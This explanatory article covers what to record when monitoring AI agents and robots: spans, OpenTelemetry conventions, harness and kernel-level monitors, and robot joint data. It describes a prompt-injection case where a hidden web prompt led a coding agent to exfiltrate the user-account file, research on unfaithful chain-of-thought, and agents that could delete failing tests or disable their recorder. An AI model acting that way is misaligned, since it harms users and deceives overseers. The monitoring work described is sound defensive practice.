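# What to Record Beyond Text When Observing AI Agents and Robots

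## What a behavioural record is and why text alone is not enough

A behavioural record is a stored, time-stamped account of what an AI agent or a robot perceived, decided and did. Engineers use such records to find faults, investigators use them to reconstruct accidents, and researchers use them to study how these systems behave. The idea is older than language models. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and roboticists have proposed an "ethical black box" to do the same job in robots. An agent built on a language model leaves behind a transcript of messages, stated reasons and tool requests. This transcript lacks much of what an investigator would want, but it contains so much readable text that it is easy to mistake for the full record.

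### How an agent and a robot work

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder", or a message for the user, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can take hundreds of rounds. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle but adds a step in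 which the agent retrieves stored memories before it plans.

A robot runs a similar loop in the physical world. Cameras, joint encoders and force sensors supply observations. A learned model called a policy turns these observations into movement commands, and actuators such as motors and grippers carry them out. Many policies predict an action chunk, which is a short series of future movements. The robot usually carries out only the first part of the chunk before the policy predicts a new one. Some robots combine the two designs, using a language model to break an instruction into sub-tasks and a policy to perform each one.

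Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot of this stacked kind to put the red cup in the dishwasher. The language model retrieves an entry from the robot's memory that places the cup on the shelf, so it plans to go to the shelf, grasp the cup, carry it to the dishwasher and put it in the rack. But the shelf is empty, and the robot has to search before its camera detects the cup on the counter beside the sink. The robot grasps the cup, drops it, and grasps it again successfully. Halfway to the dishwasher, it sets the cup down, takes a cloth and starts wiping up a spill that nobody mentioned. Then it picks the cup up again, places it in the rack and reports, "The red cup is in the dishwasher." The report is true, but anyone who read only that sentence would think the errand had gone smoothly.

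### Logs, spans and traces

Software engineers have words for the parts of a record. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that also publishes naming conventions for agent data, defines a log as a time-stamped message from a component of a system. "Gripper closed, 14:02:07" is a log. Logs usually lack context, such as which operation called the component. A span supplies that context by recording one timed operation, with its name, start, end, any details the engineer attaches, and a pointer to the operation that started it. A trace links all the records of one run so that a reader can follow their order and causes. The root span, at the top of the trace, covers the whole run.

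For the kitchen robot, the root span is the errand. The spans under it are the memory lookup, the planning calls, the trip to the shelf, each attempt at a grasp, and the wiping. The wiping span's pointer to its parent is among the most useful data in this trace because it shows how the wiping began. If it leads to a planning call, the language model ordered the cleaning. If the wiping movements fall inside the span for "carry the cup", with no new planning call, the policy started them without an order. Logs sorted by time would look much the same in both cases, since wiping follows grasping either way.

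The purpose of a behavioural record is observability, which OpenTelemetry describes as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. By its practical test, a program is properly instrumented when its developers need to add nothing more to trace a problem. Meeting that test is a convenience for a web server, because a developer who finds a gap can often add a log line and wait for the fault to recur. The test is much harder on a robot, because physical evidence such as a spill can be gone by the time anyone asks about it.

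For agents, Zhou and colleagues list what to record: every model call, tool call, memory read, memory write and decision branch, with links from each action to what led to it. That is a sensible minimum for software, but it omits physical events, such as a cup sliding out of a robot's gripper.

### What a transcript leaves out

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents a run as a sequence σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each *s* is a state of the system and each *a* is an action. If the state includes the files, machines and objects that the agent acts on, a transcript contains the actions as the model worded them but, in place of each state, only the text that a tool returned. The transcript therefore doesn't show where that text differs from the actual state.

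**Effects outside the reply.** An agent runs a test script and gets back "12 tests passed", but the script may also have emptied a folder or contacted a server. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes more than its message because tool calls can modify the machine, and for a coding agent the main output is often the edited code. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that neither the result nor the agent's own log shows what the programs launched by the agent did. The monitoring tool it presents therefore records network traffic and system calls for the agent and every process the agent starts. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or starts another program, so recording them reveals a deletion even when a script performed it.

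Such a record is complete at the operating system boundary, according to its designers, but it does not include the agent's purpose. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes another system-level monitor, gives the example of an agent instructed to find and fix a bug in a login module. The monitor captures a stream of file reads, compiler runs and test runs. Judging whether these are a legitimate way to fix the bug also requires the instruction, so the transcript is still needed alongside the system-level record.

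A reply can also be accurate and still mislead about the outcome. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finishing a task from succeeding at it, since a software build can terminate normally and leave a program full of bugs. For the kitchen robot, "place in rack: done" may mean only that the gripper opened in roughly the right spot. A camera image would show whether the object is in the rack.

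**Stated reasons.** Many current models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of working text, before they answer or call a tool. This text reads like an explanation of the model's behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how far an auditor can safely treat it as one. They gave 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) questions together with a cue about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The same cue text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the preference, they measured the fraction whose chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

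That fraction was lower on all 15 models when the cue came through a tool, by between 0.08 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for anyone recording agents, because agents get most of their new information during a task from tool results. A standing instruction to attribute information to its source did not help much. It narrowed a related gap, in how often answers followed the cue with no recorded decision, on seven models and widened it on four.

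The study has limits. The researchers wrote the tool call in advance, so the models never chose to make it, and the outputs were opinions rather than actions. Another language model did the grading. A second grader reproduced the main findings but found recorded decisions more often on every model. Absolute rates in this field are generally unreliable. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, and found that the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young also reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so a missing mention is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears.

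There is also good evidence that written reasoning can drive behaviour. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that had to move files, one of which was locked. The agents never moved the locked file when their reasoning fitted the situation. When the experimenters swapped in reasoning written for the opposite situation, the model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated grid world, where editing the reasoning text strongly shifted the model's action preferences.

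*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this. The researchers trained a simple classifier on activations, the numbers a network computes internally, and could predict with high confidence whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. Then they pushed the activations towards the opposite choice. In one case, the request was to play a song and the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music, while the altered model wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. The experiment covered two small models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

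Together, these results suggest that a chain of thought sometimes causes the action and sometimes justifies a choice the network had already made, and the text looks equally fluent in both cases. The recorded reasoning may also be incomplete. In the Codex records that Bolin reproduces, the stored reasoning consists of a summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can read.

A plain robot policy produces no written reasoning. It maps the current observation and the instruction directly to a movement command, as *Do What You Say* (2025) explains. Some newer policies write a short textual plan first, but the same paper notes that the plan may not match the physical outcome of the movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy actually decides, and reports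 that in a driving model, better reasoning and better trajectories did not consistently go together. In the kitchen, the cup slips and the gripper closes again within a second or two, below the level at which the language model operates. The slip goes unrecorded unless someone stores the gripper's position and force.

### Observed, declared and inferred signals

These gaps need different remedies, and it helps to label every item in a record by its source. An observed signal, such as a file change or a joint angle, is measured where it happens. A declared signal is something the agent says about itself, such as a goal, a plan or a reason. An inferred signal is something an analyst computes afterwards, such as the moment the goal changed.

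Observations, declarations and inferences can each be wrong in different ways. A force sensor can drift out of calibration. A declared reason may have played no part in the action. An inferred change of goal depends on the method and threshold used, so it should be recorded only alongside the data and the version of the method that produced it. These labels apply to individual claims rather than to lines of the file. If a line records that the robot produced the sentence "The red cup is in the dishwasher" at a certain time, it is an observation that the robot produced the sentence, but the cup's location is so far only a declaration.

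The table lists the categories of signal. Most rows can hold more than one kind. For example, a robot's plan is a declared signal, the steps it actually took are observed, and the difference between them is inferred.

| Category | Form in a software agent | Form in a robot | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Tool calls with arguments and results; programs started, files and network hosts touched | Commands to arm, gripper and wheels; action chunks from the policy | What did the system do, and in what order? |
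| Movement | Cursor paths and clicks, if the agent operates a screen | Joint angles, speeds, forces, gripper opening | How did the body move, and did it follow the command? |
| Surroundings | Files, web pages and database entries before and after an action | Camera images, distances, positions of objects and people | What was there to perceive, and what changed? |
| Goals | User's request, standing instructions, current sub-goal | Spoken or typed instruction, sub-task handed to the policy | What was the system meant to achieve, and did that change? |
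| Plans | Task list and its revisions | Sequence of sub-tasks, intended path | What was to come next, and how stable was it? |
| Memory | Entries read and written, text placed in the prompt | Stored map, last known positions of objects | What stored information did the system act on? |
| Internal activations | Numbers from chosen layers of the language model | The same, from the planner and from the policy | What did the network represent that its output does not show? |
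| Errors and repairs | Failed calls, retries, reversed changes | Slips, collisions, repeated grasps, emergency stops | What went wrong, and how did it end? |

### From a question to the fields

Few designers can fill every row in full detail, and a record built from whatever is easy to log tends to lack the one field an investigator needs. It is safer to start with a question, list its possible answers, and work out how the data would differ under each.

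The robot could have wiped the spill for at least three reasons, each of which would leave different evidence in the record. The language model may have detected the spill and added a step, in which case there should be a planning call just before the wiping, with the spill in its input and a wiping step in its output. A memory entry may have contained an old request to keep the counter clean, which would appear as a memory read whose text is also in the planner's prompt. Or the policy, having learned from demonstrations of kitchen work, may have begun to wipe when a cloth and a wet surface came into view. In that case there should be no new planning call, and the current sub-task should still be "carry the cup".

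The fields follow almost mechanically:

- the full input and output of every planning call
- the text and identifier of every memory entry read
- each sub-task handed to the policy, with its time
- movement commands, joint angles and camera images for the same period
- the pointer from each span to the operation that started it, and one clock for everything

The list does not include the planner's own account of why it wiped. That account is easy to keep and may suggest what to investigate, but it cannot show which of the three explanations is correct, because the planner could produce a fluent reason in any of those cases.

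Some questions depend on the order of events. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examines tool calls that change something, such as issuing a refund, and asks whether the agent established the facts that justified the call before making it. A refund can be permissible and correct in amount even if the agent never checked. The study's evaluator replays each run and compares investigations, arguments, receipts and resulting changes, without consulting the model's hidden reasoning. Similarly, we might ask whether a kitchen robot looked inside the dishwasher before adding a dirty cup to dishes that might have been clean. An image of the finished rack can't show this, so the record needs to include when the robot looked and when it placed the cup.

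No stored field can fully answer a question about what caused a behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, assume that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so they test an explanation by changing the input and running the model again. One model misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts, which is strong evidence that the names had misled it. A full investigation of this sort cost roughly one to two dollars.

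An investigator could do the same with the planner by deleting the memory entry about the shelf, rerunning the call thirty times and counting how often the plan still begins at the shelf. This requires a record of the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. The conversation as the user saw it is not enough, because harnesses add instructions to it and, in long runs, replace older parts with summaries. The slip is harder to test because nobody can rerun that grasp with the same cup at the same angle, which is a reason to record the gripper in finer detail than the planner's text.

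## Recording actions and tool-use sequences

Most investigations of an agent start from something it did, such as deleting a file or dropping a cup. For a software agent, the natural unit to record is the tool call. For the kitchen robot, it is the sub-task the language model sends to the policy, such as "grasp the red cup". Much like a tool call, a sub-task has a name, arguments and a result. The record needs enough detail to reconstruct each action, and it must preserve the order of the actions because some faults show up only in the sequence.

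### The fields for one action

The table fills in the record for the robot's first grasp, which ended with the cup back on the counter.

| Field | Value for the first grasp | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer | grasp, push, look, wipe, ask the user | Separates a preference from a lack of alternatives |
| Tool chosen | grasp | Identifies the action |
| Arguments | red cup, counter beside the sink, light grip | Separates a wrong instruction from a badly executed one |
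| Result | "object held" | Shows what the language model learned from the call |
| Permission in force | may move dishes; must ask before starting an appliance | Separates restraint from inability |
| Parent step | second planning call | Links the action to the decision behind it |
| Start and end | 14:02:05 to 14:02:08 | Gives order, duration and overlap with other actions |
| State before and after | cup upright; cup on its side | Provides a check on the result |

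The last row contradicts the result. The gripper held the cup briefly, so "object held" was true when the policy returned it. A planner that relied on that result would continue to the dishwasher with an empty gripper.

The permission field should hold the rule that applied and, if a person approved the call, who approved it and when. Designers often leave this field out because it rarely changes during a run, but without it a reader can't tell whether an agent that deleted nothing showed restraint or was kept in read-only mode by its harness. The record should also include calls that the harness refused. They are good evidence of what the agent attempted, and later inspection of the machine won't reveal them because they change no files.

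State takes the most resources to record, and copying a whole disk before every call is impractical. A lighter method is to compute a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for each project file before and after the call, then store the changed lines wherever the two hashes differ. For a robot, the equivalent is to record a camera frame and a set of joint positions before and after the action. Both methods attribute every change in that interval to the call or action, including changes made by a colleague or a second agent working at the same time.

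The model's request and the harness's execution of it are also separate events. A harness can delay a call, retry it or rewrite its arguments, for example by replacing a relative file path with a full one. Storing both versions of the arguments under a shared call identifier lets an investigator tell whether the model made a bad request or the harness changed a good one incorrectly.

### Options the agent did not take

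A list of an agent's tool calls doesn't show whether it tends to pick the riskier tool unless the list also records which tools were available for each call. Suppose a coding agent removed 50 files in a month, 40 with a permanent delete command and 10 with a tool that moves files to a recoverable trash folder. If the harness offered both tools every time, the agent picked the safer one 20% of the time. If the harness offered the trash tool on only 10 of those occasions, the agent used it every time it could.

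An analyst measures an agent's preference for a tool by dividing the number of times the agent chose it by the number of times it could have chosen it. Counting the missed opportunities requires the harness to store the tools available at every step. The same record helps explain individual actions. In the experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the model responded to a song request by setting the volume to 100, which seems bizarre unless one knows that it had no music player.

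Rejected options include more than unused tools. Some harnesses sample several candidate replies from the model and run one of them. Users decline some of the calls an agent proposes. A robot may score a dozen possible grasps and attempt the best. The software has already generated these alternatives and would otherwise discard them, so saving them requires little beyond disk space.

A stored list of options doesn't prove that the model weighed them. A stronger test is to rerun the same model call with one tool removed or renamed, much as Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters of a function, and count how often the choice changes. The rerun needs the exact tool definitions, including the written descriptions, because the model relies on that text when it picks a tool. Definitions can run to many pages but rarely change, so a harness can store each version once and put only its hash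 in each call's record.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and for the attributes (labelled values) that engineers attach to them. Many teams have invented their own names instead, but shared names let a team change its recording or analysis software without translating years of data.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* between them cover most of the agent loop. The main span types are:

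- `create_agent`: setting up an agent, usually on a remote service
- `invoke_agent`: one run of an agent
- `chat`: one call to a model, which returns text or requests a tool
- `retrieval`: one search of a document store or similar source
- `execute_tool`: one execution of a tool

OpenTelemetry later split `invoke_agent` into one form for agents on a remote service and another for agents inside the same program, and added `invoke_workflow` for larger processes such as a customer-support pipeline. If an agent makes ten tool calls, one per model reply, its `invoke_agent` span should have ten `execute_tool` spans and eleven `chat` spans beneath it, with the last `chat` span covering the final answer.

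Each attribute has a requirement level. An `invoke_agent` span must include the operation name and the model's provider. The agent's name and version and the conversation identifier are required when available, and an error class is required when the operation fails. Token counts and settings such as temperature are recommended. System instructions, messages to and from the model, and tool definitions are opt-in, so they are recorded only if an operator switches them on. By default, a compliant recorder shows that an agent ran, on which model, for how long and with how many tokens, but not what the agent read or which tools it could have used.

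OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes, also has names for the tool, the call identifier, the arguments and the result. It warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information. These attributes, together with the parent pointer and times that every span carries, fill six of the eight rows in the table above. The list has no attribute for the permission in force or for the state before and after, so a designer who wants to record them must add custom attributes.

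By definition, the result attribute holds what a tool returned "if execution was successful". A test runner usually exits with an error code when any test fails, and a recording library could reasonably treat that as an unsuccessful execution. It would then drop the output that lists the failures and keep only an error class. The older text also advised against recording tool definitions by default because of their size, while the newer attribute list advises only against filling in their optional parts. The change helps anyone studying how agents choose tools, although the optional parts may include text that influenced the model.

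The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and the details of tool calls, and 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Version 1.41 required each `execute_tool` span's name to include the tool's name. Version 1.42.0 moved the conventions to a separate repository, and according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, the project no longer maintains the old page.

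*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), published by TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, is the most recent account of the new repository. The conventions moved there in June 2026. They are labeled "Development", which means that names can still change, and the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Wang also lists operations for memory and planning. The planning operation was still an open proposal in April, when Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) argued in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* that planning should have its own span because it has its own duration, error status and place in the trace.

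Anyone adopting the conventions now should store the version number with the data and keep the original request and response. If an attribute is later renamed, a script can then translate the data without losing information.

**What libraries emit.** OpenTelemetry told libraries that already supported version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep producing the old names unless an operator sets a switch, so two products that both claim compatibility can use different names for the model's provider. In the conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) ranked a range of libraries by how closely they follow the conventions. He is an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and he presents the ranking as his own opinion, but the faults he describes are specific enough to check. One library sends every value as a string, including token counts. Others convert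 the standard names into their own before the data reaches storage. When names don't match, the dashboard shows a zero instead of an error message.

OpenLIT, a library Groves otherwise rates highly, attaches tool calls to the parent span as attributes instead of creating a child span for each call. The calls then have no start time, end time or parent of their own, so an analyst may be unable to tell how long each one took or whether two overlapped. He advises inspecting the raw span data, or running a checking tool such as OpenTelemetry's Weaver, before trusting any claim of compatibility.

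### Recording inside the harness

The harness is the obvious place to capture the fields that conventions name, because it already handles every tool request. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that captures them without changes to the agent's own code. When the program starts, the package replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original method, and writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on.

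The package sorts what it records into three groups, called surfaces:

- The operational surface holds the method calls, with their status and timing.
- The cognitive surface holds prompts, replies and any written reasoning, plan or reflection that the software can extract from a reply by looking for known markers.
- The contextual surface holds traffic with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file access. To capture it, the package patches common Python libraries so that each call to them also produces a span.

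Every event carries a surface label, a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier. An analyst can use the identifiers to trace a database query back to the method that issued it, and then to the model reply that led to the method. In the previous section's terms, the signals on the operational and contextual surfaces are observed, and the reasoning on the cognitive surface is declared.

Some of the design choices deserve caution. The package stores summaries of arguments and results, and a summary that records only a result's type would omit most of what an investigator wants. If sending data to the central store fails, the agent keeps running and the package writes to a local file instead. That is sensible for a product, but someone has to check the central copy for gaps. When a model's reply contains a marked block of reasoning, the wrapper removes the block and passes the rest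 to the agent. An agent whose later steps depended on that reasoning would behave differently with the recorder on. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low because a successful call normally produces two events and the package exports them in batches, but they report no timings and no trial on real faults.

Any recorder that works by patching Python libraries records only what happens inside the Python program that loaded the patches, so it misses whatever a separate program does after a shell command starts it. An agent that can edit its own harness could also switch the recorder off.

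### Recording at the operating-system boundary

The alternative is to record from outside the agent, where its programs interact with the operating system. The monitor in *AgentSight* collects two streams of data using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The first stream is the conversation with the model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so the monitor attaches to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data, and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. The second stream is system events: program starts, file opens and network connections. A busy machine produces a huge number of these, so a filter in the kernel keeps only those from the agent and its descendant processes.

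A correlation engine then links the two streams using three kinds of evidence. Process lineage traces each program back through its parents to the agent. Temporal proximity links a model reply to events that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching searches the arguments of later system calls for filenames, web addresses and commands from the reply. A second language model then reads the combined trace and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

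The designers claim that these signals "definitively establish" cause and effect, which is too strong. Lineage is solid evidence that a program descends from the agent. Timing is much weaker evidence, especially when several agents run at once and two replies arrive in the same half second. A matching filename could also come from an earlier instruction.

The monitor was tested on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read the machine's file of user accounts and send it to an outside server, disguised as a build step. The monitor captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model rated the run a likely attack because the actions did not fit the stated task. In the second case, a research agent repeated a failing web search. In the third, six coding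 agents worked on one project, and the trace of 3,153 merged events showed some of them waiting for each other to release locked files.

These demonstrations used runs where the designers knew what there was to find. They don't include a count of false alarms on ordinary work, which an operator would want before putting a language model in charge of alerts.

To measure the monitor's overhead, the designers timed a 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, running each three times with the monitor and three times without.

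| Job | Without monitor | With monitor | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, the basis for the headline claim of less than 3%. The slowdown on code writing is 1.1 seconds, and a remote model's response time can easily vary by more than that between runs. With three runs per condition and no reported spread, the figures support little beyond the conclusion that the slowdown is small.

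The method also misses some activity. A system call shows that a program connected to a payment service, but not the refund, which happens on someone else's computer. If the agent hands a job to a service that was already running, such as a database server or a scheduler, the filter discards the resulting work because it does not descend from the agent. The hooks for reading model traffic depend on the encryption library, so a program that uses an unsupported library needs new hooks. A tool that only rearranges data in the agent's memory may make no system call worth recording.

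### Joining the two records

Each camp is a little unfair to the other. *AgentSight* describes recording inside the harness as fragile and easy to bypass, while AlSayyad and colleagues describe system-level monitors as largely ignorant of the agent's intent, even though AgentSight reads the prompts and replies. The harness is the best source for tools on offer, permissions and parent steps. The operating system is the best source for what a command did to the machine. A serious record needs both, and the join is much easier if the designer plans for it:

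1. When the harness starts a program, it writes the process number, the machine and the start time into the `execute_tool` span. The start time matters because operating systems reuse process numbers.
2. The system monitor stores the parent of every process. An analyst can then follow any file change up the tree until reaching a process that appears in a span.
3. Both recorders use one clock. On separate machines, they also store the measured difference between the clocks.
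4. For events that still have no match, the analyst falls back on arguments and timing, and labels those links as inferred.

When a tool runs on another machine, the request must include the trace identifier. The MCP conventions provide for this, though Wang cautions that not every implementation does it. If the remote service belongs to another company, the practical substitute is to store whatever receipt it returns, such as a refund number.

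Mismatches between tool calls and system events are often the most useful output. A deleted folder with no corresponding tool call may be a side effect of a test script, like the one in the previous section that reported twelve passing tests, or routine background activity. A tool call with no system events may have run on a remote server or returned a stored answer, or the monitor may have missed the events. The kitchen robot's "grasp" sub-task likewise needs to be matched with the lower-level commands that reached the gripper's motor.

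### Measures on a sequence of calls

Once the calls are in order, an analyst can compute patterns across them, such as how often one type of call follows another. For example, if a coding agent searches for a file, opens it, and then edits and tests it four times, it makes ten calls with nine transitions: one from search to open, one from open to edit, four from edit to test, and three from test back to edit.

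Write n(a→b) for the number of times tool *b* directly follows tool *a*. The estimated chance that *b* comes next after *a* is

P(b | a) = n(a→b) / Σ_c n(a→c)

where the sum runs over every tool *c* that ever follows *a*. In this run, each tool has only one successor, so every observed transition has a probability of 1. The entropy of the next tool, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is given the current one, is therefore zero. Such regularity might suggest a machine going round in circles, or it might be a programmer's ordinary working rhythm.

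The results of the tests settle it. Suppose one run produced 5, 3, 1 and 0 failing tests, and another produced 5 every time.

| Measure | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 10 |
| Transitions | 9 | 9 |
| Edit-to-test transitions | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy of the next tool | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Failing tests after each edit | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Reduction from first test to last | 5 | 0 |

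The first agent is progressing and the second is stuck, yet every measure computed from tool names alone is the same for both. A reader cannot tell the two runs apart from a record that omits results or reduces them to "command completed".

Counts of failing tests can mislead. Without a test run before the first edit, nobody can tell whether that edit helped. The count might stay at five because the agent repaired two tests and broke two others between runs. An agent can also reach zero failures by deleting the tests that fail. For example, the total number of tests could fall from 12 to 10, 8 and 7 while failures fell from 5 to 3, 1 and 0, with the same seven tests passing each time and nothing repaired. The record should therefore include the name and outcome of every test, along with the changed lines in the test files.

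The repeated web search in *AgentSight* is an easier loop to detect. The agent, built on GPT-4o mini, called the search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error, and sent the same call again. The monitor detected the unusual use of resources and passed the trace to the second model, which identified a persistent tool error. A much simpler rule that raises an alert when the same tool, arguments and result occur three times in a row would probably have worked. But that rule would miss the stuck programmer, whose edits differ each time, and would produce a false alarm for an agent that checks once a minute whether a long build has finished.

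A rule based on outcomes is better at detecting the stuck programmer. One version raises an alert when three tests in a row fail to improve on the best result so far. It fires at the fourth test of the second run and never in the first. But it would also fire on a run of 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, where the agent spent four attempts ruling out wrong explanations and then found the right one. "Stuck" is an inferred signal, so the record should keep the rule and threshold next to the label.

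Analysts can pool transitions from many runs and compare the successful runs with the failures. Task difficulty confounds this comparison because hard tasks tend to produce both more edit-and-test cycles and more failures. An analyst who ignores this will wrongly conclude that testing is harmful. Finding a pattern that is common in failed runs also doesn't identify the step that caused the failure, which is a separate problem. If a model requests two searches in one reply and they run in parallel, their order in the log reflects which started or finished first, not a decision by the agent.

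Sampling can distort all of these measures without anyone noticing. To save space, many monitoring systems keep only a fraction of their data. Dropping whole runs at random leaves the remaining sequences intact, but dropping individual spans can create false transitions. If a test span between two edits is dropped, the record shows one edit directly following the other. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available when a span starts so that software can decide whether to keep it. These include the operation, the provider and the model, but none of them indicates how the run will end. A team that wants to keep every failed run therefore has to hold each trace until it finishes before deciding whether to keep it.

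## Recording a robot's movement and surroundings

A tool call returns text, but a movement leaves no record unless sensors measure it as it happens. The record of the kitchen robot's first grasp contains the result "object held", but its final state shows the cup lying on its side. Explaining how both happened requires data from below the sub-task level: where the software told each joint to go, where the joint went, what the fingers touched and what the cameras captured.

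### Commanded and actual positions

A joint's controller receives a commanded position many times a second and drives the motor towards it. A sensor called an encoder measures the actual position. The gripper's position depends on the joint angles, so it also has a commanded and an actual value.

Suppose a cup stands 400 mm from the robot's base, but the gripper closes at 370 mm and misses it. If the command was 400 mm, the command was right and the arm fell short, perhaps because a motor was weak or the elbow hit a cupboard. If the command was 370 mm, the arm moved as commanded, and the fault lies in the policy or in the cup position it received. Distinguishing these cases requires recording both commanded and actual positions, because the actual positions are identical in both cases and the commands alone would make the first look like a perfect grasp.

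The two values can differ even when the arm is working properly. An arm that moves at 0.5 metres a second and responds 20 milliseconds late trails its commanded position by 10 mm throughout the movement. Many arms that work near people are also designed to yield when something pushes them. An analyst needs a few normal runs of the same movement to know how large a gap to expect.

Recording both the commanded and measured positions of a gripper's fingers can let an analyst detect when an object slips, even if the fingers have no force sensor. To hold a cup 80 mm wide, the controller might order the fingers to close to 60 mm. The cup stops them at 80 mm, and the motor keeps pressing. If the cup slips out, the fingers travel the remaining 20 mm and the gap between the two positions disappears.

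"Commanded" also needs a definition, because several programs may alter a command before it reaches the motor. A safety limiter can cap the speed, and a smoothing filter can round off the path. The record should hold at least the policy's original output and the final value that reached the motor controller. Otherwise, investigators may blame the policy when it commanded a reasonable movement and a limiter cut it short. Designers should also record where the encoder sits, because an encoder on the motor side of a slipping belt will show that the joint reached its target when it did not.

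### The other fields

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that supervising a live robot takes so much attention that engineers prefer to study failures afterwards, which is a practical reason to record widely. It recommends logging, over time, sensor data (ideally without loss), the state and parameters of the robot's behaviour software, controller variables and the robot's configuration. It also calls for software that can replay them together, with a time slider and a 3D reconstruction. The table adapts this advice to the kitchen robot.

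| Field | Example | What is uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed and force | Elbow at 0.3 radians a second, 12 newton-metres | Whether the arm moved freely or pushed against something |
| Contact | Left finger touching, right finger not | Whether the fingers ever held the cup |
| Pose (position and orientation) | Gripper above the counter, tilted 10 degrees | Whether the approach angle caused the slip |
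| Coordinate frame | "Relative to the robot's base" | Where any stored position is |
| Sensor calibration | Camera's mounting angle and lens values, with date | Whether the robot misplaced the cup |
| Map version | Kitchen map 14 | Which place "the shelf" referred to |
| Detected objects and people | Red cup, 92% confidence; one person, 1.4 m away | What the software registered in the scene |
| Camera images | Frames from the head and both wrists | What was there to register |
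| Policy version | Identifier of the exact model file | Which model to test |
| Human takeover | Operator steering from 14:03:10 to 14:03:25 | Whose movements these were |

Detections and images need separate rows so that readers can see when the detector missed something in the image, such as the spill. A policy that works directly from images could still have reacted to the spill, so a missing detection doesn't prove that the spill played no part in the wiping.

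Engineers easily forget to record when a person takes over from the robot's policy. Joint angles look much the same when a person steers the arm by remote control, so an analyst who doesn't know about the takeover may credit the policy with a rescue the person performed. Labeling every command with the current source of control adds almost nothing to the log.

### Frames, calibration and maps

A stored position is a set of distances from an origin along some axes. The origin and axes together are called a coordinate frame. A robot has many frames, including one each for the base, each camera, the gripper, and the map of the kitchen. "Cup at 0.30, 0.10" refers to a different place in each frame.

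To convert a position from a camera's frame to the base's, software rotates it and then shifts it:

p_base = R · p_camera + t

Here R is the camera's rotation relative to the base and t is the camera's position in the base's frame. For example, a wrist camera at (0.50, 0.20) metres, pointing 90 degrees to the left of the robot's forward direction, detects the cup at (0.30, 0.10) in its own frame. Applying R gives (−0.10, 0.30), and adding t gives (0.40, 0.50) in the base's frame. If the record doesn't name the frame, a reader who takes the original numbers as base coordinates will place the cup 41 cm from where it was. The reader couldn't detect the mistake from the numbers alone, since both places are on the counter.

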